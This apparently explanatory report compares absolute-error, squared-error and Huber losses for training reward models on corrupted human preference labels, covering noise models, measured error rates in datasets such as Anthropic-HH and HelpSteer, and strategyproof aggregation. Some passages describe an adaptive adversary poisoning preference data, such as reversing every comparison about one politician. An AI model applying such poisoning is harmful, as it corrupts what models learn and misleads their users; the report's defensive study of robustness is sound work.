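# Absolute-error and squared-error losses under corrupted human preference labels

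## Preference data, corrupted labels and the two losses

Preference data are recorded human judgements about an AI system's outputs. Developers use them to teach language models things that are hard to write down as a rule, such as which of two answers is more helpful. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators judge responses and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements as a score. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

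Some preference labels are wrong because an annotator misreads a prompt, clicks at random to finish sooner, or tries to sabotage the model. Training still treats every label as evidence, and how much a wrong label distorts the model depends on the loss, the formula that turns the gap between prediction and label into a penalty. Two of the oldest losses are absolute error (L1) and squared error (L2). Statisticians have long favoured L1 for data with gross errors, but whether that advice applies to preference data depends first on what the annotators recorded.

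### Ratings and comparisons

A preference label is either a rating of one response or a comparison of two. NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset contains helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. UltraFeedback contains overall ratings from 1 to 10, given by GPT-4 instead of human annotators. A comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt someone preferred, without a numerical score.

Training a reward model on ratings is ordinary regression, and Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, set it out that way. The model reads a prompt with its response and outputs a score r, and training minimises the average loss between r and the recorded rating y. The two losses are

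L1 = |r − y|  and  L2 = (r − y)².

Suppose the model predicts 7. A recorded 6 costs 1 under either loss. A recorded 1 costs 6 under L1 and 36 under L2. The slopes matter even more than the values, because training moves the model along them. The slope of L2 is 2(r − y), so a label's pull grows in proportion to its distance from the prediction. The slope of L1 has size 1 at any distance, and a wildly wrong label pulls no harder than a slightly wrong one. (For a single quantity, L2 leads to the mean of the ratings and L1 to the median.)

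Comparisons need a further assumption, since nobody wrote down a score for the model to match. The Bradley–Terry model supplies it. Each response has an underlying reward, and the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

Equal rewards give p = 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Under this model, an honest annotator sometimes picks the response with the lower reward, which makes error rates hard to measure.

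Each record labels one response the winner, y⁺, and the other the loser, y⁻. The margin, m = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻), is the difference between the model's scores for the two responses, and it is positive when the model agrees with the recorded label. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood means minimising the logistic loss, −log σ(m), over the dataset. The loss is about 0.05 at m = 3 and about 3.05 at m = −3. Reversing a label reverses the sign of m. If the model had ranked the pair correctly by a margin m, the reversal adds exactly m to the loss, so a flipped label raises the loss more when the model was more confident.

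Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, retrace the derivation. In RLHF the language model π maximises its expected reward minus β times its divergence from the starting model π₀, where β sets the price of drifting away. That problem has an exact solution, in which π(y) is proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant that all responses to the prompt share. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, which leaves a margin that contains only the two language models:

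m = β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)].

DPO puts this m into the same logistic loss, so training on a wrong comparison directly raises the language model's probability of the worse response relative to the better one.

L1 and L2 can also be used for comparisons, with σ(m) as the prediction and 1 as the label, though the error then never exceeds 1. Many comparison datasets for DPO began as ratings, and their creators formed pairs by labeling the higher-rated response the winner. An error in a rating then either reverses the order of the pair or leaves it unchanged, so an error of three points can do the same damage as an error of nine.

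### Ways for a label to go wrong

A label is corrupted if it differs, by accident or on purpose, from the one the intended judge would have given. The intended judge is whoever the developers want the model to satisfy. The contamination fraction, ε, is the share of labels that are corrupted.

How far a corrupted label can be from the true one depends on the label's type. On an open scale, where annotators may enter any number, the error can be any size. Someone who means 8 can type 800, and an attacker can type 8 million. A comparison has only two possible values, so corruption can only reverse it. Closed rating scales fall in between. On HelpSteer's scale, no label can be off by more than 4, so the classical case for L1, which relies on unbounded errors, is somewhat weaker there.

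The effect of corrupted labels depends on both the size of the errors and which labels are wrong. Theorists have several standard models of which labels go wrong.

The simplest is the uniform random flip. Each comparison reverses with probability ε, independently of its content and of every other comparison. If the intended judge prefers A with probability p, the record shows A with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

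With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 0.74. The flips move every preference probability towards 0.5 but leave the majority on the same side as long as ε is below 0.5. Experimenters like this model because they can create the flips themselves. For example, *PLC-DPO* (2026) takes pairs derived from UltraFeedback and swaps the chosen and rejected responses independently at rates of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30%. These swaps add to any errors already in UltraFeedback, so the data with a 0% swap rate is not clean.

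Label noise is one-sided when one label is flipped more often than the other. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use one error rate, ε₊, for pairs whose first response is truly better and another, ε₋, for the rest. Their example is an annotator who always picks GPT-4's response over GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. If GPT-4's response always comes first, ε₊ is 0 and ε₋ is 1. They argue that one-sided noise is equivalent to symmetric noise because swapping the two responses in a pair reverses its label. After the order is randomly shuffled, both kinds of pair have the same error rate, qε₊ + (1 − q)ε₋, where q is the share of pairs whose first response was better before the shuffle.

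That equivalence needs care. If GPT-4 wrote the better response in 80% of pairs, the shuffled data have an error rate of 20% for both answers, which looks like uniform noise. But every one of those errors still sits on a pair where GPT-3.5 did better, and a reward model that can recognise GPT-4's style can learn the annotator's bias as though it were a preference. Shuffling deals with a bias towards a position on the screen, not with a bias towards an author. (The formal noise model of Nishimori and colleagues also keeps both rates below one half, which leaves their own GPT-4 example outside it.)

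Xu and colleagues generalise this model by replacing ε in the formula above with a rate ε_x that depends on the prompt and the pair of responses. They treat annotation as a true judgement followed by possible corruption, with a probability that can depend on features such as response length, since long texts tire the reader. For two long, dense answers, ε_x might be 0.4, which turns a true preference of 0.8 into a recorded 0.56, while for two one-line answers it might be close to zero. Where ε_x exceeds one half, the recorded majority favours the wrong response, and more labels of the same sort only make the mistake look more certain.

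For ratings the standard model is Huber's mixture, after the statistician Peter Huber, which the lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) define as

(1 − ε)F + εH.

Each rating comes from the honest distribution F with probability 1 − ε and otherwise from H, which can be any distribution. For example, if 5% of ratings come from a script that gives every response a 10, then ε is 0.05 and H puts all its probability on 10. Some of those tens will be correct by chance, so ε is an upper bound on the share of corrupted labels. H can shift the average rating by any amount if it lies far enough from F. The mixture also applies to comparisons. If H represents an annotator who clicks at random, half of the labels from H are correct, so the result is the same as flipping honest labels uniformly at rate ε/2.

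The remaining distinction is what the adversary knows. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines corruption as oblivious when the adversary must choose which samples to corrupt, and how, before seeing the data. For example, a group of hired raters might agree beforehand to give the lowest score to the first hundred items they receive. Huber's mixture is a weaker form of oblivious corruption because its bad points must also be independent of one another, which these raters' scores are not.

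*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adaptive adversary, which inspects all N comparisons and then alters up to εN of them as it likes. It can change both the labels and the behaviour under comparison. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, an ε of 1% allows a thousand changes, which could be enough to reverse every pair about one politician and touch nothing else. Mandal and colleagues call this "Huber contamination", but it is much stronger than Huber's model. In the survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), Huber's adversary cannot see the honest points and may only add outliers, while an adversary that can change the sample after seeing it belongs to the "strong contamination model". In theory, seeing the data does not always help the adversary. *Adaptive and oblivious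 statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves, among other results, that Huber's model is equivalent to an adaptive variant of itself. Still, a robustness guarantee for "Huber contamination" can mean quite different things in different papers, so it is worth checking which adversary a paper assumes.

### How much of real preference data is wrong

The true labels are unknown, so every estimate of how many labels are corrupted relies on other models, error-detecting software, or asking the same person again. These estimates differ a lot.

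*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024) was an early attempt to check the reliability of human preference labels. Yeh, Tao and colleagues used eight reward models, strong for their time, to score each pair in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of human comparisons. They also released a cleaned dataset, HH-Clean. In 7.11% of pairs, none of the models' scores matched the human label, and in a further 18.66%, only one to three did. Some labels in the first group are clearly wrong. In one pair, the user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The dataset lists a response that suggested asking the dog as better than one that suggested a dog bed and toys.

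Pan and colleagues give more recent figures, from software called Cleanlab that flags labels as probably wrong. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 38.97% of HH-RLHF (another name for Anthropic-HH) and 47.77% of SHP, a set of human preferences. The last two figures are doubtful, because a true error rate near 50% would make the labels almost worthless and no person checked the flags. They may be high partly because Pan and colleagues model single responses. The winner of a comparison is only better than its partner, and software that assesses it alone may well class it as bad. Low figures are also weak evidence that labels are correct. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit with an independent reward model, found that UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings and HelpSteer's averaged scores often disagreed with that model's judgement, although Cleanlab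 flagged few labels in either dataset.

A label that a model rejects may also be an honest minority opinion. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise to be corrected when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as information about the people the model will serve when it comes from annotators' beliefs and experience. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise separates annotation errors from subjective ambiguity. Yeh and colleagues found evidence for this distinction when they asked three new annotators to judge a sample of the pairs and explain their judgments. Where all eight models and most of the new annotators rejected the recorded label, 64% of cases were simple mislabelling. Where the new annotators disagreed among themselves, mislabelling accounted for 2% of cases, and nearly all the rest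 came from subjective questions or from different criteria and thresholds for a good answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that some preferences stay ill-defined even under a structured annotation protocol.

When the same person rates something twice, any difference between the scores can't come from disagreement between people. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two datasets with 100-point scales for cases where one annotator had rated near-identical material more than once. In PRISM, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 19.91% of such cases. One annotator gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. The figure for PluriHarms is 35.66%, but more than half of those cases involve prompts that ought to get different scores. Among the prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of cases differed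 by more than 30 points. They doubt that all of this is error in the usual sense, because a person with no opinion about a greeting has no true rating to compare the scores against.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is very small, and a repeat answer of "about the same" counted as a failure to agree.

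Even a large and careful version of that test could not determine ε. Suppose each participant has a fixed favourite in every pair and records the wrong one 20% of the time. The two sessions then match on a pair with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If instead nobody makes errors and participants choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with p = 0.8 on every pair, the probability of a match is also 0.68.

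## What each loss estimates: the mean, the median and the cost of each

In the simplest case, n annotators give one response the ratings y₁, …, yₙ, and training finds the single score r that minimizes the total loss over those ratings. L1 and L2 can lead to different scores even when every rating is honest, so choosing between them partly means choosing what to estimate.

### Deriving the mean and the median

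Under L2, the total loss is the sum of (r − yᵢ)², and its slope is twice the sum of (r − yᵢ). The loss is lowest where the slope is zero. At that point, the total distance from r to the ratings below it equals the total distance to the ratings above it, which is true only of the mean.

Under L1, each rating below r adds 1 to the slope and each rating above r subtracts 1, however far away it is. These contributions cancel when r has as many ratings below it as above it, so r is the median. (With an even number of ratings, any score between the middle two will do.)

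Suppose five annotators give ratings of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 7.4 and the median is 7. If the last annotator types 90 instead of 9, the mean rises to 23.6 and the median stays at 7. If the fourth annotator also types 80 instead of 8, the mean rises to 38 and the median is still 7. The median changes only when a third annotator makes the same mistake, typing 70 instead of 7, and it then jumps to 70.

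The same holds for a whole distribution of possible ratings instead of five. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows how much confusion comes from ignoring the difference. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and two forecasters. One knew the process behind the price and predicted its true mean each day, while the other predicted 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the informed forecaster had a much lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but a slightly higher average absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). The mean was a poor prediction under absolute error because the price distribution was so skewed that its median was only 0.455 times its mean. Predicting the median instead reduced the absolute error to 0.86. Comparisons of reward models have the same problem, since testing with absolute error favours a model trained with L1 and testing with squared error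 favours one trained with L2.

### Influence and breakdown

The influence function describes what a very small amount of contamination does to an estimate. Let T(F) be the estimate that ratings from a distribution F lead to as their number grows. Now replace a small share t of the ratings with the value x. If δₓ is the distribution that always gives x, the influence of x is

lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t.

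For the mean, the numerator is t(x − μ), where μ is the honest mean. The influence is therefore x − μ, which has no upper limit.

If the new ratings are above the median, the share of ratings below the old median falls from 1/2 to (1 − t)/2. The median therefore moves up until it has passed another t/2 of the ratings. If f is the density of the ratings near the median, this shift is about t/(2f). Dividing by t gives an influence of 1/(2f) for any x above the median and −1/(2f) for any x below it. For a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, f is 0.399 and the influence is 1.25 in size.

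Apart from a constant, these are the slopes of the two losses. *Short course on robust statistics* derives the same relationship for a broad class of losses, so choosing a loss with a bounded slope gives an estimate with bounded influence. According to *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), bounded influence also keeps the approximate bias bounded when contamination is slight.

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of ratings that must be corrupted to move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single corrupted rating can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which goes to 0 as the dataset grows. The median's is 1/2, the highest possible for any estimate that rises by a constant when every rating rises by that constant. This limit exists because, if half the ratings are corrupted, they could be a copy of the honest half shifted up by a million, and nothing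 in the data would show which half is honest.

An estimate can be badly wrong long before it breaks down. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) propose a finer measure, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. In a large standard normal sample, they would have to change about 19% of the ratings to move the median by half a standard deviation, but only one rating to move the mean that far.

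### How far contamination moves each estimate

In Huber's mixture, (1 − ε)F + εH, a fraction ε of the ratings come from the bad distribution H and the rest from the honest distribution F. The bad ratings move the mean by εΔ, where Δ is the distance from the honest mean to the average bad rating, so for a fixed ε, doubling that distance doubles the error.

The median moves furthest when all the bad ratings are on the same side of it. If the honest ratings are standard normal and Φ(b) is the share of them below b, the new median is the b that solves (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2. That gives

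b = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

The shift does not depend on Δ. It is 0.07 for ε = 0.05, 0.14 for ε = 0.1, 0.32 for ε = 0.2 and 0.97 for ε = 0.4. For small ε it is close to 1.25ε, which the influence function predicts and *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) also derives. *Short course on robust statistics* reproduces a rule of thumb that such predictions are quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For the median, half the breakdown point is ε = 0.25, where the prediction is 0.31 and the true shift is 0.43, so the rule is a bit too optimistic here.

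When ε = 0.1 and the bad ratings are all at 10, the mean moves by 1.0 and the median by 0.14. If they are all at 1,000, the mean moves by 100, but the median still moves by 0.14. If they are all at 1, the mean moves by only 0.10, less than the median's 0.14. The two shifts are equal when the bad ratings are about 1.4 standard deviations from the honest mean. So L1 protects against gross errors but is slightly worse than L2 against small errors that all go the same way, such as those of a rater who is a little too generous.

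An adversary who can see the ratings and change them does more damage to both estimates. If the adversary changes the lowest 10% of values in a standard normal sample to 10, the median moves to the 60th percentile of the original sample, a shift of 0.25, and the mean rises by about 1.18.

Deleting outliers before averaging can fail because outliers distort the statistics that people use to find them. With 10% of the ratings at 10, the overall mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 3.15, which puts the bad ratings 2.86 standard deviations from the mean. The common rule of deleting anything beyond three standard deviations would keep all of them. Moving them further out also increases the standard deviation, so when 10% of the ratings share a single wrong value, they never reach three standard deviations from the mean.

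### What L1 costs

On clean normal data, the median is a noisier estimate than the mean. For a large sample of n ratings, n times an estimate's variance is the average of its squared influence. On standard normal data, that average is 1 for the mean and 1.25², or π/2 ≈ 1.57, for the median, so L1 needs 57% more ratings than L2 for the same precision.

This ranking assumes normally distributed errors. Fox and Weisberg (2018), in *Robust Regression in R*, note that L1 gives the maximum-likelihood estimate when errors follow a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. With such errors, L2 needs about twice as many ratings as L1 for the same precision.

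A larger dataset reduces this noise but not the bias from contamination. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, bounds the error of the median on contaminated normal data by a constant times (1/√n + ε). The first term is sampling error and the second is error from contamination. No estimator can improve on either term by more than a constant factor.

For example, suppose that 1% of ratings are at 5 and the rest are standard normal. The mean has a bias of 0.05 and the median a bias of 0.013, but the mean varies less from sample to sample. The expected squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, is lower for the mean (L2) up to about 156 ratings and lower for the median (L1) beyond that. At ten times that number, L2's expected squared error is nearly three times L1's.

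L1 has another drawback if the developers want the mean, because more data will not close the gap between the mean and the median. The gap is at most one standard deviation. It can't exceed the average distance of the ratings from the median, which can't exceed their average distance from the mean, because the median is the score that minimises absolute error. The average distance from the mean, in turn, can't exceed the standard deviation.

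The mean and median are equal in symmetric distributions, but in others they can differ by almost one standard deviation, the maximum possible. If 51% of annotators score a response 0 and 49% score it 10, the mean is 4.9, the median is 0 and the standard deviation is 5.0.

### A skewed example

Suppose annotators assign penalty points for the faults in a response, with no upper limit. The penalties follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most are small and a few are large. The standard deviation is also 1, and the median is 0.69. L1 estimates the median, so if the developers want the mean, L1 is 0.31 too low even when every penalty is correct. The table shows what happens when some of the penalties are wrong.

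| Bad ratings | L2 estimate | L2 error | L1 estimate | L1 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 5% at 5 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10% at 5 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 10% at −3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.41 |

With 5% of penalties at 5, L2 is still closer to the true mean. The two losses have equal errors at about 6%, and at 10% L1's error is less than half of L2's. L1's error shrinks as contamination increases, because the skew puts the median below the mean and the corrupted penalties push it back up. At ε = 0.21 L1 gives exactly the true mean, but only because the two effects happen to cancel, so this isn't evidence that L1 is robust.

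That luck is absent in the last row, where bad ratings at −3 pull the median down, in the same direction as the skew. These ratings are as far from the mean as those at 5, so L2's error stays the same size, but L1's more than doubles, making the two errors about equal. Choosing between the losses on skewed data therefore requires some idea of whether the bad labels are too high or too low.

A trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the ratings at each end and averages the rest, does better than both losses here. If the share trimmed from each end equals ε, its error is 0.05 with 5% of penalties at 5, 0.11 with 10% at 5, and 0.27 with 10% at −3. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* recommends it for distributions that may not be symmetric. Its error is of the order of √ε standard deviations if the honest ratings merely have a finite variance, and of the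 order of ε√log(1/ε) if their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. In both cases, the error vanishes as ε goes to zero, while L1's approaches 0.31. The trimming share has to be at least ε, but ε is unknown. A trimmed mean also doesn't carry over directly to training a model, because it is a procedure for a sorted list of ratings and not a penalty on each rating.

### The Huber loss

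Peter Huber's compromise, from 1964, is to square small errors and take the absolute value of large ones. With a threshold k, the Huber loss is

½(r − y)²  if |r − y| ≤ k,  and  k|r − y| − ½k²  otherwise.

The term ½k² makes the two pieces of the loss equal at distance k. A rating's influence on the estimate grows with its distance from the estimate up to k and then stays constant. A very large k gives the mean, and the estimate approaches the median as k shrinks towards zero.

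Huber also showed that this compromise is the best possible in a particular sense. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, describe his argument as a game. A statistician chooses the loss, and "nature" then chooses the contaminating distribution H that makes the estimate's variance as large as possible. If the honest ratings are standard normal and H is symmetric, the statistician's best choice is the Huber loss with the k that solves

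2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε),

where φ is the standard normal density. The solution is about 1.95 for ε = 0.01, 1.40 for ε = 0.05, 1.14 for ε = 0.1 and 0.86 for ε = 0.2. More contamination calls for a lower threshold, closer to L1.

Nature's best reply has the shape of a normal curve between −k and k, with exponential tails outside that range. It carries the least information about the centre of any contaminated distribution in the game. L2 gives the maximum-likelihood estimate for a normal distribution, L1 for a double-exponential one, and the Huber loss for this hybrid of the two.

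The table below compares the three losses at ε = 0.1. Variances are multiplied by n, and the last column gives the largest shift that one-sided contamination can cause.

| Loss | Variance, clean data | Worst variance, symmetric contamination | Worst shift, one-sided contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.00 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Huber, k = 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 0.17 |
| L1 | 1.57 | 1.94 | 0.14 |

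Huber's result covers only the third column. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) points out, he measured robustness by the worst variance under symmetric contamination, which doesn't bias any of these estimates. His result leaves out the most concerning case for preference data, in which a group of raters all push a score in the same direction.

If the only aim is to limit the worst shift, the median is the best choice. *Short course on robust statistics* proves this for any honest distribution that is symmetric with a single peak. Suppose the honest ratings centre on 0, and let b again be the median's largest shift. An adversary can leave the honest curve alone to the left of b and add bad ratings to the right of it until the distribution is symmetric around b. Adding them to the left of −b instead gives the same shape centred on −b. The two distributions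 differ only by a shift of 2b, so any estimate that moves with the data must differ by 2b between them and be off by b or more in at least one case.

Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, allow asymmetric contamination and look for the estimates that do best on bias and variance together. The table alone gives good reason to use the Huber loss when honest ratings are roughly normal. Its worst shift is only 0.03 larger than L1's, and on clean data its variance is 8% higher than the mean's, compared with 57% higher for L1.

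These thresholds assume that the honest ratings have a standard deviation of 1. On real data, k must be proportional to their spread. If the standard deviation is 15 points on a 100-point scale, a threshold of 1.14 points makes the Huber loss almost the same as L1.

Without a good estimate of ε, a common choice for the Huber threshold is 1.345 standard deviations, which Fox and Weisberg say gives 95% efficiency on normal data. This means that the mean's variance is 95% of the Huber estimate's. They estimate the standard deviation by dividing the median absolute residual (the median distance between ratings and predictions) by 0.6745, because half of a normal distribution is within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre. With the usual formula for the standard deviation, outliers would raise the threshold meant to limit their influence. If 10% of standard normal ratings are moved to 10,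 that formula gives 3.15, while the median-based estimate is about 1.14.

Loh (2021), in *A modern take on Huber regression*, chooses the scale by Lepski's method. The method computes estimates at a series of increasing scales and picks the smallest scale whose estimate agrees, within sampling error, with the estimates at all larger scales. For regression with heavy-tailed errors, she proves that the resulting estimation error is, up to a constant, what the statistician could have achieved by knowing the true scale.

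### Closed rating scales

On a closed scale, no estimate can move arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point no longer distinguishes the two losses. Under Huber's mixture, the mean moves by at most ε times the distance from the honest mean to the farther end of the scale. If the honest mean is 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 and ε = 0.1, corrupted labels can lower the mean by at most 0.3 and raise it by at most 0.1.

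How much L1 helps depends on the length of the scale relative to the spread of honest ratings. Suppose honest ratings on a 100-point scale are roughly normal, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. A rating of zero is then eight standard deviations from the mean, and replacing 10% of the ratings with zeros lowers the mean by 8 points and the median by about 1.4. This is close to the classical case. On a five-point scale, a bad rating is rarely more than a few standard deviations from the honest mean, so bad ratings can distort the L2 estimate much less.

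On a coarse scale, changing a few ratings can also move the median by a whole point. Suppose that 1,000 annotators rate a response from 0 to 4, with 510 giving it a 3 and 490 a 2. Changing 11 of the threes to twos moves the median from 3 to 2 and the mean from 2.510 to 2.499. If changed ratings must stay on the scale, Ke and Avella Medina's threshold breakdown point for a one-point shift in this example is about 1% for the median and about a third for the mean.

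In other cases the median hardly moves. If 800 annotators give a 3 and 200 give a 2, an adversary has to change about 300 ratings before the median moves, and by then the mean could have dropped by 0.9. So on a short scale, L1 is more robust when a larger majority gives the median rating, and least robust for responses on the border between two scores.

The median also hides differences between responses on a coarse scale. If 60% of annotators give each of two responses a 3, and the rest give the first a 2 and the second a 4, the means are 2.6 and 3.4. Both medians are 3, so L1 gives the two responses the same score even when every label is honest. On a scale with only two values, the median is the answer most annotators gave.

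## The median as a target when people disagree or misreport

So far, this report has treated the median as a way to estimate a true central value from ratings that may be corrupted. But people often disagree sincerely about a response, and then no single rating is the true one. Developers still have to combine the ratings into one score, and annotators who know how that score is calculated may misreport their own ratings to influence it. Both sincere disagreement and misreporting give developers reasons to make the median itself the target.

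### Exaggeration

Suppose five people rate a response 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean and the median are both 5. The person who gave the 8 thinks 5 is too low and changes their rating to 10. The mean rises to 5.4 and the median stays at 5. On a scale with no upper end, the same person could enter 23 and get a mean of exactly 8.

The median is strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Someone whose honest rating is above the median, for example, can only change it by reporting a number below it, which moves the median further from the score they want. Someone whose honest rating is the median already has the score they want.

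This argument assumes that the possible scores lie on a line and that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each person has a favourite score and likes other scores less the further they are from it on either side. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Black showed in 1948 that under these conditions the median is strategyproof and wins a majority vote against any other score. Moulin (1980) proved something close to the converse in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*. Suppose a rule asks people only for their favourite score, treats everyone alike, and never picks a score when another would suit everyone better. If the rule is strategyproof, it must take the median of the n reports combined with fewer than n fixed ballots that the designer sets in advance.

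The Huber loss isn't in that family. With a threshold of 2, the Huber estimate for the five ratings above is 5. The person who gave the 8 can't raise it, because that rating already has the maximum influence, but the person who gave the 6 can raise it to 5.5 by reporting 10. The textbook median can also be manipulated when the number of ratings is even. With ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, averaging the middle two gives 5, and the person at 6 can raise the result to 6 by reporting 8. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines the median as one of the two middle values rather than their average.

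The fixed ballots let a designer give minorities more weight. If 60 of 100 people want a score of 0 and the other 40 want 10, the median is 0 and the mean is 4. Adding 99 fixed ballots at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 9.9 makes the median of all 199 numbers 4, and still nobody can gain by lying. In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) identify this rule, with its evenly spaced ballots, as the only strategyproof one that is anonymous, continuous and proportional in this sense.

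This section has so far covered only one source of corrupted labels, which Chen and colleagues call strategic noise. They place it between random and adversarial noise because a well-chosen rule could stop people from adding it. Careless annotators and saboteurs have other motives, and their labels still shift the median by the amounts given in the previous section.

### From one score to a regression

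A reward model predicts scores for many responses, so the result for a single score isn't enough. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) extended that result to regression. In the paper's example of how L2 fails, two people have true values of 2 and 0, and the model must predict the same number for both. If both report truthfully, L2 gives 1. If the first person reports 4 instead, L2 gives 2, which is the value that person wanted.

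Dekel and colleagues proved that regression with L1 loss is group strategyproof, meaning no coalition can lie in a way that helps one of its members without hurting another. Moving a label further from the fit on the same side doesn't change the slope of the L1 loss, so it doesn't change the fit. To change the fit, someone has to report a value on the other side of it. They show that whenever lies change the fit, at least one of the liars ends up with a prediction further from their true value.

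The theorem has four conditions:

- Each person supplies one label and cares only about the prediction at that point.
- Nobody can alter the inputs.
- The set of functions that the model can choose from is convex, so a blend of any two of them is also allowed.
- A fixed rule breaks ties between equally good fits.

Chen and colleagues found that weights and convex regularisation don't make median regression manipulable, as long as they don't depend on the reported labels. Replacing the median with another quantile can make a regression manipulable, although it is safe for a single score. Dekel and colleagues proved that any strictly convex loss whose slope grows without limit, such as L2, gives someone a reason to lie on some dataset, unless the model can fit every possible set of labels exactly.

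Ratings for a reward model meet the second condition, because annotators don't usually write the prompts or responses. The first condition is a bigger problem, since one annotator may rate hundreds of responses. Suppose a model must give five responses the same score. One annotator's true ratings for three of them are 0, 0 and 10, and another's for the remaining two are both 10. The median is 10, which gives the first annotator a total error of 20. If that annotator instead reports 0 for all three, the median falls to 0 and the annotator's total error falls to 10. Neural networks also generally fail the convexity condition. For preference data, the theorem therefore gives reason to expect less exaggeration under L1 but doesn't guarantee it.

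Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 laboratory study in which participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof method. It also cites the fashion chain Zara, whose store managers inflated their requests for scarce items because the company used those requests to forecast demand. Annotators probably have weaker motives to misreport than store managers, because few of them will ever use the model they help train or know how their labels affect it.

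Strategyproofness reduces accuracy even when everyone is honest. For a single score, the median's average squared error is the variance of the ratings plus the squared gap between the median and the mean. Since that gap can't exceed one standard deviation, the median's squared error is at most twice the mean's. In the earlier example of a 51/49 split between 0 and 10, the median's squared error is 49 and the mean's is 25. Chen and colleagues proved that no strategyproof linear regression can guarantee a squared error below twice the minimum, and Huang and colleagues found that the best possible guarantee for d coefficients is d + 1 times the minimum. They achieve it with a form of L1 that gives more weight to people whose inputs let the model's predictions move further towards their labels. With ten coefficients, the squared error could be up to eleven times the minimum.

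For a single score, randomising can lower the worst-case ratio from 2 to 1.5. The best rule that Huang and colleagues found returns, with equal probability, either the mean or the rating of one person picked at random. When the rule returns the mean, someone who exaggerates by one point shifts the score by 1/n of a point in their favour. When it returns one person's rating, they have a 1/n chance of being picked, and the score is then one point further than they wanted. These effects cancel out, so exaggerating gains them nothing on average. This only works if people mind an error in proportion to its size. If they mind it in proportion to its square, randomising doesn't improve the worst case.

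### Strategic labellers in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who care about how the trained model behaves. Each of K labellers compares N pairs of responses and has a reward function that puts weights on d known features of a response. The aim is to maximise the labellers' average reward, so the target is still a mean, and the median is used only to get honest labels.

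In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the first of two labellers values only feature 1 and the second only feature 2. Response A has half a unit of each feature, while response B has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. Honest labels lead to A, which is worth 0.5 to each labeller. But if the first labeller answers as though feature 2 were as bad as feature 1 is good, the average of the two reward functions favours B, which is worth 0.75 to the first labeller and nothing to the second. The researchers also prove that, under an existing method that maximises average reward, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case reduce the true average reward almost to zero.

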